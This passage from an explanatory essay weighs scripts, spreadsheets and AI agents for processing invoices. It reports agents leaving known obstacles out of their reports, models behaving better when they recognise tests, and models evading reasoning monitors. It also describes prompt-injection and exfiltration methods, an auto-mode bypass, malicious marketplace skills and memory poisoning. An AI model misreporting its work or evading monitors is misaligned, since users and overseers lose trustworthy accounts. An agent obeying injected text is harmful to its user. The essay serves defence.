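The last is probably the best general rule, and OpenAI already treats being hard to undo as one sign of risk. But the same action can be reversible in one place and not in another, so the rule takes some care to apply. Many mailboxes keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so they can be recovered unless someone empties the trash first. Sharing a file is reversible only until the other person has read it. Similarly, Robb could have canceled the sale, but the stranger would still have known his address.

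Another approach has a second AI model review each action and involve the user only when something looks wrong. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code in March 2026 as auto mode. In its tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer is less reliable than a perfectly attentive person, but perhaps more reliable than someone who has already approved forty requests that day. It also works at 07:00, when Ana isn't there to approve actions herself.

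An approval can be out of date by the time the person gives it. If the agent asks at 07:00 whether to send a supplier a question about a bill, and Ana approves at 11:00, the supplier may have sent a corrected bill in between. The UT Austin slides therefore put a recheck between the approval and the action, to confirm that the situation is still the one the person approved. A script with an added approval folder needs the same step.

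Ana can avoid most of this because her task contains almost nothing irreversible. With standing permissions, the agent can read mail, save a copy of an attachment, add a row and write to her own address. Under her longer instruction, it sets awkward documents aside and reports them, so the run finishes on time and she gets the questions in her morning message, when she has time to think about them.

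## Hidden instructions and add-ons written by strangers

Ana writes her agent's instructions, but other people write most of what it reads. Anyone can email her an attachment, and the agent opens it at 07:00 with all the permissions she has granted. If she installs a skill, the agent also follows steps that somebody else wrote. An outsider can use either an attachment or a skill to misuse her agent's permissions.

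### Why a model can mistake an invoice for an instruction

If someone writes a request for a copy of Ana's mailbox into an invoice, her script ignores it because the request doesn't match any of the script's patterns. The script follows its code and takes only values from the invoice.

A language model has no such division. The agent's software joins Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice into one sequence of tokens for the model to process. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models follow instructions in any text they receive and can't reliably tell who gave them. Developers do label each part of the text with its origin, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that a passage's style influences models more than its label does, according to Willison's *163 posts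 tagged “prompt-injection”*.

A person may not be able to see the instructions. White text on a white page is invisible when Ana opens the PDF, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else. In July 2026, Willison described how Håkon Måløy used hidden text in a document to make Microsoft's Copilot for Word change the draft someone was writing. Copilot could also copy the hidden text into the new document, from which it could spread to others in the same way. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix but found none that covered every version of the attack.

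Badly written scripts have a similar weakness. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases, which take their commands in a language called SQL. If a script builds a command by pasting in a supplier's name, the right punctuation in that name can make the database end the command early and run the rest of the text as a new one. An attachment's filename can cause the same trouble in a script that pastes it into a command line. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never reads a value as a command, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

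### A message that asks for the whole inbox

Suppose a message arrives on Wednesday with the subject "Overdue invoice". The attached PDF looks ordinary, but hidden text in it asks for every message in the mailbox to go to an outside address, and for the agent's report to leave this out. A defense could stop the attack at six points:

1. **Delivery.** If the agent reads only mail from suppliers on Ana's list, the message never reaches the model. This fails if the attacker has broken into a supplier's mailbox, or if the filter checks only the displayed name, which anyone can fake.
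2. **Screening.** A separate model can look for suspicious text first. In an older test of Meta's screening software LlamaFirewall, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without it and 1.7% with it, *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports.
3. **The model's own judgment.** Developers train models to ignore orders that turn up in the material they process.
4. **The search.** The agent can forward only what it can open. If Ana has connected a mailbox that receives nothing but invoices, the attacker gets invoices.
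5. **The exit.** A program outside the model, such as Muse's Sentinel, can refuse to send anything to an unknown address.
6. **Approval.** If the software asks Ana first, she can say no.

The second and third defenses make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Willison is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through. The sixth defense is weaker than it looks. Willison reports that when Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests shown to 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it. Limits on what the agent can open and where it can send data are more reliable, since they work even when the model follows the hidden instructions.

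Blocking email isn't enough to stop an agent from leaking private data, because when it opens a web address, the site's owner sees the whole address, including any data the agent has written into it. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by letting Claude's page-reading tool open only addresses the user had typed or other tools had returned. Ayush Paul got around the rule with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. He wrote instructions on the site for Claude to find its user's profile by following the links letter by letter, so the order of the visits spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the person's city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

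Even the morning message to Ana could leak data if it contained a picture or link whose address included stolen text. A plain text message without links avoids that. The invoice task doesn't need a browser.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to mislead it into sending out the private data. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

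Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check. "Change state" means any lasting change, such as deleting a file or paying a bill, so [C] is broader than the third part of the trifecta, which covers only sending data out.

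Ana could set up her agent in several ways, each of which gives an attacker different opportunities.

| Setup | Private data it can read | Text from strangers | Where it can send data | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox, may send email | all her mail | yes | anywhere | sheet, folder, outgoing mail |
| Main mailbox, may write only to Ana | all her mail | yes | Ana | sheet and folder |
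| Invoice mailbox, may write only to Ana | invoices | yes | Ana | sheet and folder |
| Invoice mailbox, known suppliers only, may write only to Ana | invoices | rarely | Ana | sheet and folder |

Only the first of the four setups completes the trifecta. The Rule of Two is harder to apply. Taken literally, the second setup still has all three of the rule's properties, because adding a row changes the spreadsheet. Ana would then have to approve every row, but the run is meant to finish before she sits down.

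Meta's own example supports a milder reading. In it, an Email-Bot that reads an inbox and sends replies receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail. Meta suggests three remedies, which are processing mail only from trusted senders, keeping the bot away from private data, or letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Meta counts the bot as lacking [C] under the third remedy, even though it can still send some email. Permission to edit one spreadsheet seems about as narrow, especially if the program keeps earlier versions.

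An attacker could still do damage without taking any data out. Hidden text might cause the agent to skip a competitor's invoice, move a due date to next year or replace a supplier's bank details. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, or users who approve a warning without thinking. Ana's 07:00 run is a background task, and Meta also acknowledges that the rule fits such tasks badly because human approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

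The mixed script, which calls a model only for unfamiliar invoices, handles this better than any of the four setups. The model has no tools, so hidden text can at worst cause three wrong values, which the script's checks may catch. Researchers have proposed a similar design for full agents, called Dual LLM, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* found no mainstream agent that had adopted Dual LLM or a related design called CaMeL. A programmer can get much of the same protection today with an ordinary script.

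### How often attacks succeed

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the attackers know and how many times they can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. Each participant could write part of one email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. Participants had a great deal of help, because they saw the agent's conversation up to that point, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could watch the result and try again.

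An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent fooled in the same way could leave an invoice out of Ana's sheet.

| Test | Target | What the attackers could do | Successes |
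|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | write part of what the agent read, with full knowledge of the task and unlimited retries | 8,648 of 271,588 |
| Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, June 2026 | OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | send it emails | 0 of about 6,000 |
| Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | use 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen | 0 of 720 |
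| Johann Rehberger, August 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 5 | prepare an archive for it to download | about 80% |

In the competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often against better models. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since a real attacker rarely sees the conversation or knows which tools the agent has.

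But a low success rate per attempt is less comforting when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each message has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 different messages has a 39% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.995^100). If the chance per message is 8.5%, at least one success is almost certain. Participants also kept succeeding at a steady pace throughout the competition, so they weren't running out of ideas. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

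Irarrázaval's challenge is closer to Ana's situation. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an OpenClaw assistant to leak a secret by emailing it, and Willison reports that nobody succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Many people probably tried the same few tricks, so the evidence is weaker than that. The assistant also had written instructions not to reveal passwords or run commands because of an email, which Ana's agent would not have unless she or its developer added them.

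Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test to measure auto mode, the reviewing model in Claude Code. The same calculation for 720 failed attempts allows a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. A month later Rehberger, a security researcher, found a way past auto mode. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive containing a file with the same name as a standard software component, and a routine step then ran the attacker's file instead. This was not prompt injection in the strict sense, because Claude had not followed a hidden instruction, but the distinction matters little to the computer's owner. In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

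2026 models seem much harder to hijack than earlier ones. Willison, who has criticized AI companies' claims about this for years, accepts that their training appears effective, but still advises against using agents where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right for Ana too, who can accept a small risk of a false row in her spreadsheet but shouldn't take the same risk with her entire mailbox.

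### Muse's remaining weakness

Meta acknowledges that Muse is vulnerable to hidden instructions. According to Sheasha's description of Muse's design, the model "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", however strong it is. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that an early version of the model was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent, and Mathrubhumi reports that injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. Meta also offers a bounty of up to $130,000 for an injection that affects one user, which suggests that it considers such attacks possible, though it presumably doesn't expect to pay often.

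*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers used a chain of several flaws to show that a single malicious web page could expose a Muse user's private chats. Meta (2026) had promised in its launch announcement that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to *ИИ больше нельзя верить* (Antipov, 2026), the page also got Muse to rewrite its own memories, and Sentinel, the last barrier, did not react while the chats went to an outside server. Hidden text may not have been the main cause, because a browser flaw can let a page's code take control even if the model ignores every word on the page.

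The rewritten memories are worrying because they remain after the run ends. If a message tricked Ana's agent into saving a note that the print shop had a new bank account, every later run would start from that false note, even after she deleted the message. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists this attack, called memory poisoning, among the problems that model developers still have to work on.

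Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta's newer Muse Wonder models carry more context from one conversation to the next. This makes their memory more useful, but also a better target for attackers. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, but they have to know that a false memory exists before they can remove it. Ana's script, by comparison, records only which messages it has handled.

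### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is meant to instruct the agent, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to hide an instruction in an invoice. OpenClaw's users share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

The security firm Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on February 1 that 341 (12%) were malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading bots. Their setup instructions told the user to download a ZIP file, sometimes locked with a password, or to run a script from another website. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency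 team, compares this to an older trick that persuades people to install harmful software themselves.

Published counts vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Number of skills | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over 230 | harmful skills found on ClawHub and GitHub from January 27 to February 1 |
| 341 of 2,857 | malicious skills in Koi Security's audit |
| 1,184 | malicious skills that researchers had linked to 12 accounts by February 5 |
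| "hundreds" of more than 3,016 | skills that VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, found either insecure or malicious |
| 283 of 3,984 | skills that exposed passwords or keys through bad design, found by the security firm Snyk |

A few attackers account for most of the malicious skills. One campaign, which Koi Security named ClawHavoc, was behind 335 of the 341. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that a single account uploaded 677 of the 1,184. Snyk's figure, which Digital Applied reports, counts skills that put passwords into the text the model reads, where a prompt injection could expose them, whether or not the skills are malicious.

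OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. The scanner first compares a fingerprint of the files with those of known malware. If it finds no match, an AI tool analyzes what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that it also rescans every active skill daily, since an author can change a skill after approval. OpenClaw also appointed a head of security and set up a formal way to report vulnerabilities.

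Scanning can check only what is on the marketplace. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 skills from one account that kept the harmful part on a website outside ClawHub. Between February and May, five malicious skills got past the scans, according to Bagisto's *OpenClaw Marketplace Found Hosting Malicious AI Skills Despite Security Scanning*. Some hid in files too large for the scanner. Others contained no conventional malware but misused the agent's normal abilities to make money, for example by inserting links that earned the author a commission. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found skills with the ClawHavoc malware that an account had published as late as May 17.

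A shared IFTTT rule can't do most of this because its author can only combine triggers and actions from the menu, whereas a skill can contain any instruction or code. Ana doesn't need a skill, since her own paragraph already describes the task. If she wants one anyway, she should refuse any that asks her to download a program or paste a command from elsewhere.

### What happened to an alarming count about IFTTT

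Shared automations caused a similar alarm in 2017. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Milijana Surbatovich and colleagues analyzed about 19,000 IFTTT rules, then called recipes, and judged about half potentially unsafe. They labeled each trigger and action by who could see the information and who could influence it. A recipe was potentially unsafe if it moved private information somewhere more public or let a less trusted source affect something more trusted.

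By that test, Ana's simple rule that saves the attachment of any email with "invoice" in the subject line would probably count as unsafe, because a stranger can put a file in her folder by sending such an email. This weakness does little harm if she never opens an attachment she doesn't recognize.

In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Camille Cobb and colleagues examined 732 rules that 28 users had installed and asked the users about them. Far fewer rules posed a realistic risk than the earlier analysis had suggested. For instance, a rule that copies photos from one social network to another can look like a leak, but it exposes nothing new if both accounts are already public. The sample was small, and the researchers also found risks that the earlier method had missed, such as home devices that recorded visitors and neighbors.

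The same correction probably applies to several of the counts about agents. Snyk's 283 skills and VirusTotal's "hundreds" include skills that, much like the IFTTT recipes, could cause harm. How much they cause depends on who installs them and what those people's agents can reach. The competition's success rates show what a well-informed attacker can do, not how often ordinary users are attacked.

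The 341 skills Koi Security found are different. Most people who shared IFTTT recipes presumably meant well, while the people behind ClawHavoc set out to steal, and a password stealer is unsafe however it is used. The number of victims is uncertain. Some of the skills had thousands of downloads, but people may have downloaded them without following the setup instructions, and security researchers download malicious skills too.

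Finding out would take a study like Cobb and colleagues', but of agents instead of rules. It would be harder, because an IFTTT rule does the same thing every time and a researcher can judge it by reading it. With an agent, the researcher would also have to examine what it read and did over many runs, and people may be reluctant to share records that contain their email.

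## Noticing and undoing mistakes

If an invoice is missing from Ana's spreadsheet, she can't tell from the sheet whether hidden text made the agent skip it or the agent overlooked it. The sheet looks tidy, and she gets no warning that anything went wrong. This is called a silent failure. The longer it lasts, the harder it is to repair, because people pay bills and make plans using the wrong figures.

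### What a failed run leaves behind

When a program ends on a Unix computer, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. Ordinary cron takes no action when a job fails, and its entry in the system log shows only that the job started. Its emails may never reach the owner, because many home computers have no mail program for cron to use. The emails then end up in a local mailbox that nobody opens, or cron discards them.

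A script can also return an exit code of zero when one of its steps has failed, because a simple script returns the code of its last command. Suppose Ana's mailbox password has expired. The login fails and the script finds no new invoices, but it still compares the old due dates and sends her the usual message. That last step worked, so the exit code is zero. A programmer can avoid this by adding a line that stops the script at the first error.

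A spreadsheet gives even less information. If a formula adds up rows 2 to 40 and Ana enters an invoice in row 41, the total is too low but looks normal.

An agent writes a report, such as "I added two new invoices to your spreadsheet. Nothing is due within three days." Both sentences can be true even if the agent couldn't open a locked PDF containing a third invoice, so the user can't tell from the report alone whether the work is complete.

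| Tool | What Ana sees when an invoice is missing | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Cron job | exit code 0 and an ordinary log | the script lists every supplier's email that produced no row |
| IFTTT rule that saves attachments | one file fewer in the folder | a weekly search of the mailbox, compared with the folder |
| Spreadsheet filled in by hand | a total that is slightly too low | a list of suppliers who bill every month, with gaps marked |
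| Agent | a fluent report that leaves it out | a mailbox search, compared with the rows the agent added |

People naturally check a spreadsheet by picking some rows and comparing them with the PDFs. This can find wrong amounts, but not an invoice that has no row. Auditors therefore work in both directions, from the records to the documents to see whether the entries are genuine, and from the documents to the records to see whether anything is missing. To find a missed invoice, Ana has to start from her inbox.

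She should also ask for a message every morning, even when there is nothing new. If no message comes, she knows something went wrong. Programmers do much the same for cron jobs by having each job contact a monitoring service when it finishes. The service alerts them if a job doesn't make contact on time.

### How often people make spreadsheet errors

Researchers have measured silent errors most thoroughly in spreadsheets. Raymond Panko, who has studied them since the 1990s, reviewed experiments in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets from written problems. The review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), found mistakes in at least 1% to 2% of cells. Two sets of experiments by Panko and Halverson compared people working alone with groups:

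| Experiment | Who built each spreadsheet | Spreadsheets | Share with an error | Share of cells with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | one person | 42 | 79% | 5.6% |
| 1997 | two people | 23 | 78% | 3.8% |
| 1997 | four people | 11 | 64% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | one person | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 2000 | three people | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |

Working in a group helped a good deal, but there were few groups, and working in pairs made little difference to the share of spreadsheets with an error. Panko and Sprague found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience.

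These were students solving exercises, but the rates in real businesses are similar. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found errors in 0.9% to 1.9% of their formula cells. At a rate of 1%, a sheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent.

Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) distinguishes "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove once someone points them out, from "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even then. If Ana's sheet has $24 instead of $240, she can confirm the error by opening the PDF. If it has two identical charges from the print shop, only the shop may know whether it made one delivery or two.

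### Why people trust their own spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets rarely test them, and overconfidence is one likely reason. *A Novel Approach to Formulae Production and Overconfidence Measurement to Reduce Risk* (2008) points out that overconfident people may never test a spreadsheet or question whether it is right.

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) suggests that people also reason badly about how small risks combine. In its second experiment, participants estimated their chance of making a mistake in a single cell. With an error rate of 12.5% per cell, the whole spreadsheet would have a 99.6% chance of containing an error, which is higher than the real rate and far higher than people's estimates for a whole spreadsheet. So people can admit that they often make mistakes and still believe that the finished spreadsheet is probably correct.

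The same reasoning could mislead someone who uses an agent. Ana may accept that her agent sometimes misreads an invoice but still assume this month's sheet is correct.

### Gene names that became dates

Excel has silently changed gene names in biologists' data since at least 2004, and the problem is unusually well documented. Many genes have short names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone types or pastes these into Excel, it treats them as dates and changes them to "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". The user gets no warning, and the changes are easy to miss in a list that may have thousands of rows.

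In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. They used a program to flag suspicious files, then opened each one to confirm the error. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had at least one corrupted gene name. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, which suggests that nobody had looked at it properly before publication.

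The study got a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya and colleagues checked whether the problem had declined. They screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists (30.9%). This doesn't mean the problem had become worse since 2016, because the later study covered many more journals and its software also recognized five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so a corrupted gene name can end up as 42430, which is March 1, 2016. Within the later study, the rate barely changed, from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020.

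Publicity therefore seems to have done little, even among scientists whose work depends on the names. *Gene Updater* reports a smaller check, which found date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022. By then, the official naming committee for human genes had started renaming the affected genes, changing MARCH1 to MARCHF1, for example. Microsoft later added a setting to turn off some automatic conversions.

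Copying the gene names into a new sheet and sorting them reveals most of these errors, because anything that has become a date or number moves to the top. Ziemann and colleagues recommend this simple check, but few people do it unless they already suspect a problem.

Excel can change Ana's invoice numbers too. It may turn "3-12" into March 12, and it drops the leading zeros from "00417". If the supplier sends the bill again, a formula that looks for the same number won't find a match, and Ana could pay twice. Formatting the empty column as plain text prevents this, whether Ana, a script or an agent fills it in.

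### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which linked high government debt to slow economic growth. They calculated that in 20 advanced economies since 1946, growth averaged −0.1% a year in the years when public debt was above 90% of gross domestic product. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending.

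Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results for a class and couldn't. They sent him their working spreadsheet. The formula for the average covered rows 30 to 44, but the countries were in rows 30 to 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Herndon and two professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a critique in 2013 that put the average at 2.2%. The well-known formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The rest came from decisions about which years to include and how to weight the countries. For example, a single year in New Zealand, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their method and their broader conclusion that high debt goes with slower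 growth.

Nobody can say what the error cost, because governments had other reasons for cutting spending. The size of some other spreadsheet mistakes is clearer. The Canadian power company TransAlta lost $24 million in 2003 after a cut-and-paste error. In 1995 the investment company Fidelity miscalculated by $2.6 billion because an accountant left out the minus sign on a $1.3 billion loss. An agent that entered Ana's credit note as a bill would make the same sign error on a smaller scale.

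The Reinhart-Rogoff mistake lasted three years while experts around the world discussed the result. Anyone who counted the rows in the formula's range would have found 15 instead of 20, but most readers had only the published average, which looked plausible. Herndon found the error by redoing the calculation from the data and then examining the formula.

### Testing aids for spreadsheets

Telling people to be careful had not worked, so researchers in end-user software engineering tried to build testing into the spreadsheet. They wanted to give people some of the benefits of professional testing without training them as programmers.

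The best-known method is "What You See Is What You Test", developed from the late 1990s by Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means untested. When users see a value they know is right, they tick a box in the cell. The software works out which parts of the formulas produced that value, and the border gradually changes from red through purple to blue.

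Suppose a formula in Ana's sheet leaves a cell blank if she has paid the invoice and otherwise shows whether it is due within three days. If she ticks the result for an unpaid invoice, the border turns purple, because she hasn't yet tested the part for paid ones. To turn it blue, she also has to try a paid invoice, so she tests both branches of the formula without needing to know the term "branch".

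In an experiment published in 2000, people who used the method tested significantly more effectively and efficiently than people without it, despite having no training in testing theory. They were also less overconfident, which may partly explain the improvement. Later versions could suggest values to try.

Burnett's group also let users attach assertions to cells. An assertion is a statement that should always be true, such as "this amount is between 0 and 5,000", and the software marks any value that breaks it. In a 2003 experiment, assertions helped people correct spreadsheets. The harder problem was getting people to write them, since even professional programmers often don't.

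Part of the reason is that testing takes effort right away, and its benefit is uncertain. Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described this as an investment of attention. Ana wants to know which bills to pay, and she may spend ten minutes testing only to learn that everything was already fine. Ko and colleagues likewise stress that end-user programmers care mainly about the job the program is for, so software quality comes second.

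Burnett's group responded with a strategy called "surprise, explain, reward". The software put an unexpected assertion in a cell to make the user curious, explained it when the user pointed at it, and then rewarded the user by revealing errors. Participants started to write their own assertions. But these were small studies with research software, and the colored borders never became a standard part of commercial spreadsheets.

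### Which methods carry over to agents

Burnett's approach works because formulas are predictable. Once Ana has ticked a result, the tick remains valid until somebody changes the formula or the cells it depends on. An agent's trial run doesn't guarantee that later runs will go the same way, although it can still reveal that the agent has misunderstood her instruction.

Test cases are more useful if Ana keeps them. She could set up a separate folder with a credit note, a repeated invoice, a bill in pounds and a scan that is hard to read. Whenever she edits her instruction or the company changes the model, she can have the agent enter these in a blank sheet and compare it with a sheet she knows is right.

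Assertions carry over best, because they check the result and don't depend on how the agent produced it. They should be ordinary formulas in the spreadsheet, so that they run every time and the agent can't forget them. If the issue date is in column C and the due date is in column D, this formula marks an impossible date:

`=IF(D2<C2,"CHECK DATE","")`

Another formula could mark any amount more than three times the supplier's usual bill. Ana should tell the agent not to edit these columns or, better, put the formulas in a second spreadsheet that the agent can't open.

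Comparing the sheet's total with last month's catches only large errors. Suppose 30 invoices came to $6,000 last month. If the agent misses the $96 electricity bill this month, the total falls by 1.6%, which Ana probably wouldn't notice among the normal changes. Comparing the list of suppliers with last month's works much better. If the electricity company bills her every month and has no row by the 25th, something is wrong. Many suppliers who bill irregularly send statements listing all their unpaid invoices, and she could check the sheet against those.

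She could also send the mailbox a made-up invoice for $1 once a month and check whether it appears in the sheet and the morning message. This tests the whole process, including the schedule, the access to her mailbox and the agent's judgment, though only on an easy invoice.

Burnett's group tried to extend its method beyond formulas. In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (2011), Todd Kulesza and colleagues had people test a program that sorted messages by topic. Their software pointed users to the messages the program had most likely sorted wrongly, for instance those it had sorted with low confidence. It also applied each user's judgments to very similar messages. People found significantly more mistakes this way than by looking on their own, and they checked an average of 117 messages in ten minutes.

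An agent could similarly list the five invoices it rates as least certain at the top of the morning message. Checking those would be a better use of Ana's time than checking five at random, as long as they are more likely to contain mistakes. The sorting program calculated its confidence as a number, whereas an agent may just write that it is sure.

Asking someone else to check also helps, though they will miss some mistakes. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals inspecting a spreadsheet found 63% of the planted errors, and groups of three found 83%. A second agent is cheaper than two colleagues, but if it uses the same model as the first, it may well misread the same date in the same way.

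### What agents leave out of their reports

Most people will check an agent's work by reading its own summary, so it matters whether the summary is honest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than September's GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

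*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's overview, which calls these "known obstacles", meaning the model had run into the problem and then left it out of its report. That is worse than overlooking an invoice, because the information Ana needed was available during the run. The result also means an update can make an agent better at the work but worse at reporting on it.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduce these omissions. In her longer instruction, Ana tells the agent to report documents that don't fit the rules, but she doesn't cover a PDF that the agent can't open or a mailbox search that stops halfway. She could add: "List every email with an attachment that you did not enter, and give the reason. Tell me about any step that failed."

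The problem may be more common in real use than in tests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model reports more honestly when it recognizes a test, its test results will look too good. The two models' similar scores did little to reassure Mowshowitz, who already thought GPT-6 Astra behaved badly.

Early testers of the new models also complained that tasks ended too soon and answers were confusing, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, but it agreed that the experience could be better. Early stopping is especially hard to notice in a task like Ana's, because a sheet with 8 of the week's 10 invoices looks finished.

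Asking the agent afterward why it did something is no more reliable, as Jason Aten found with Muse. A 2025 Anthropic experiment tested explanations more systematically by slipping hints into exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to get its answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. That model is old, but the problem persists in newer ones. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

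### Audit trails

An audit trail is more trustworthy than the model's own summary if ordinary software writes the trail. The program that runs the agent's tools can record each request, the time and the result, regardless of what the model writes later. If the model writes the record itself, the record can have the same gaps as the summary.

Meta promises that Muse shows a complete record of what it has done and what it plans to do. The list of plans could be more useful, since Ana can still stop something that hasn't happened. It is less clear what record a Dot keeps of its actions.

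A missed invoice may leave no mark even in a complete trail, but the trail is useful for finding the cause once Ana knows that something is missing. Suppose she notices that the electricity bill has no row. The trail might contain this entry:

> 07:00:04. Searched email for "invoice" with attachment, since Monday 07:00. 1 result.

She can see at once that the agent searched for a word that isn't in the bill. She would not have seen the mistake from the agent's summary, "I checked your inbox for new invoices".

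No published study appears to have measured how often people read the audit trails of personal agents. People probably read them rarely, since almost all the entries are routine. In the test of Alloy, only 2 of 12 people noticed a diagram changing on their screen, and a trail usually takes extra clicks to open. A short morning message with the counts (emails searched, invoices found, rows added) would give Ana most of the benefit. Ideally, the software around the model would do the counting.

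### What can be undone

Once Ana has found a mistake, the cost of repairing it depends on what the agent did and on what has happened since.

| Action | Can Ana undo it? | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or renamed a file | yes | a record of the old name and place |
| Added a wrong row | yes, unless someone has already paid from it | the original invoice |
| Overwrote a file | only if a copy exists | a backup or an earlier version |
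| Bought something | sometimes | a seller or payment service that accepts returns |
| Sent an email | no, once it has left | a draft or a delay beforehand |
| Gave out an address | no | a limit set in advance |

Companies can make some actions easier to reverse. Muse can pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe that offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. If Muse buys Ana the wrong shoes and the purchase qualifies, she can return them for free, but she still has to go to the trouble of sending them back.

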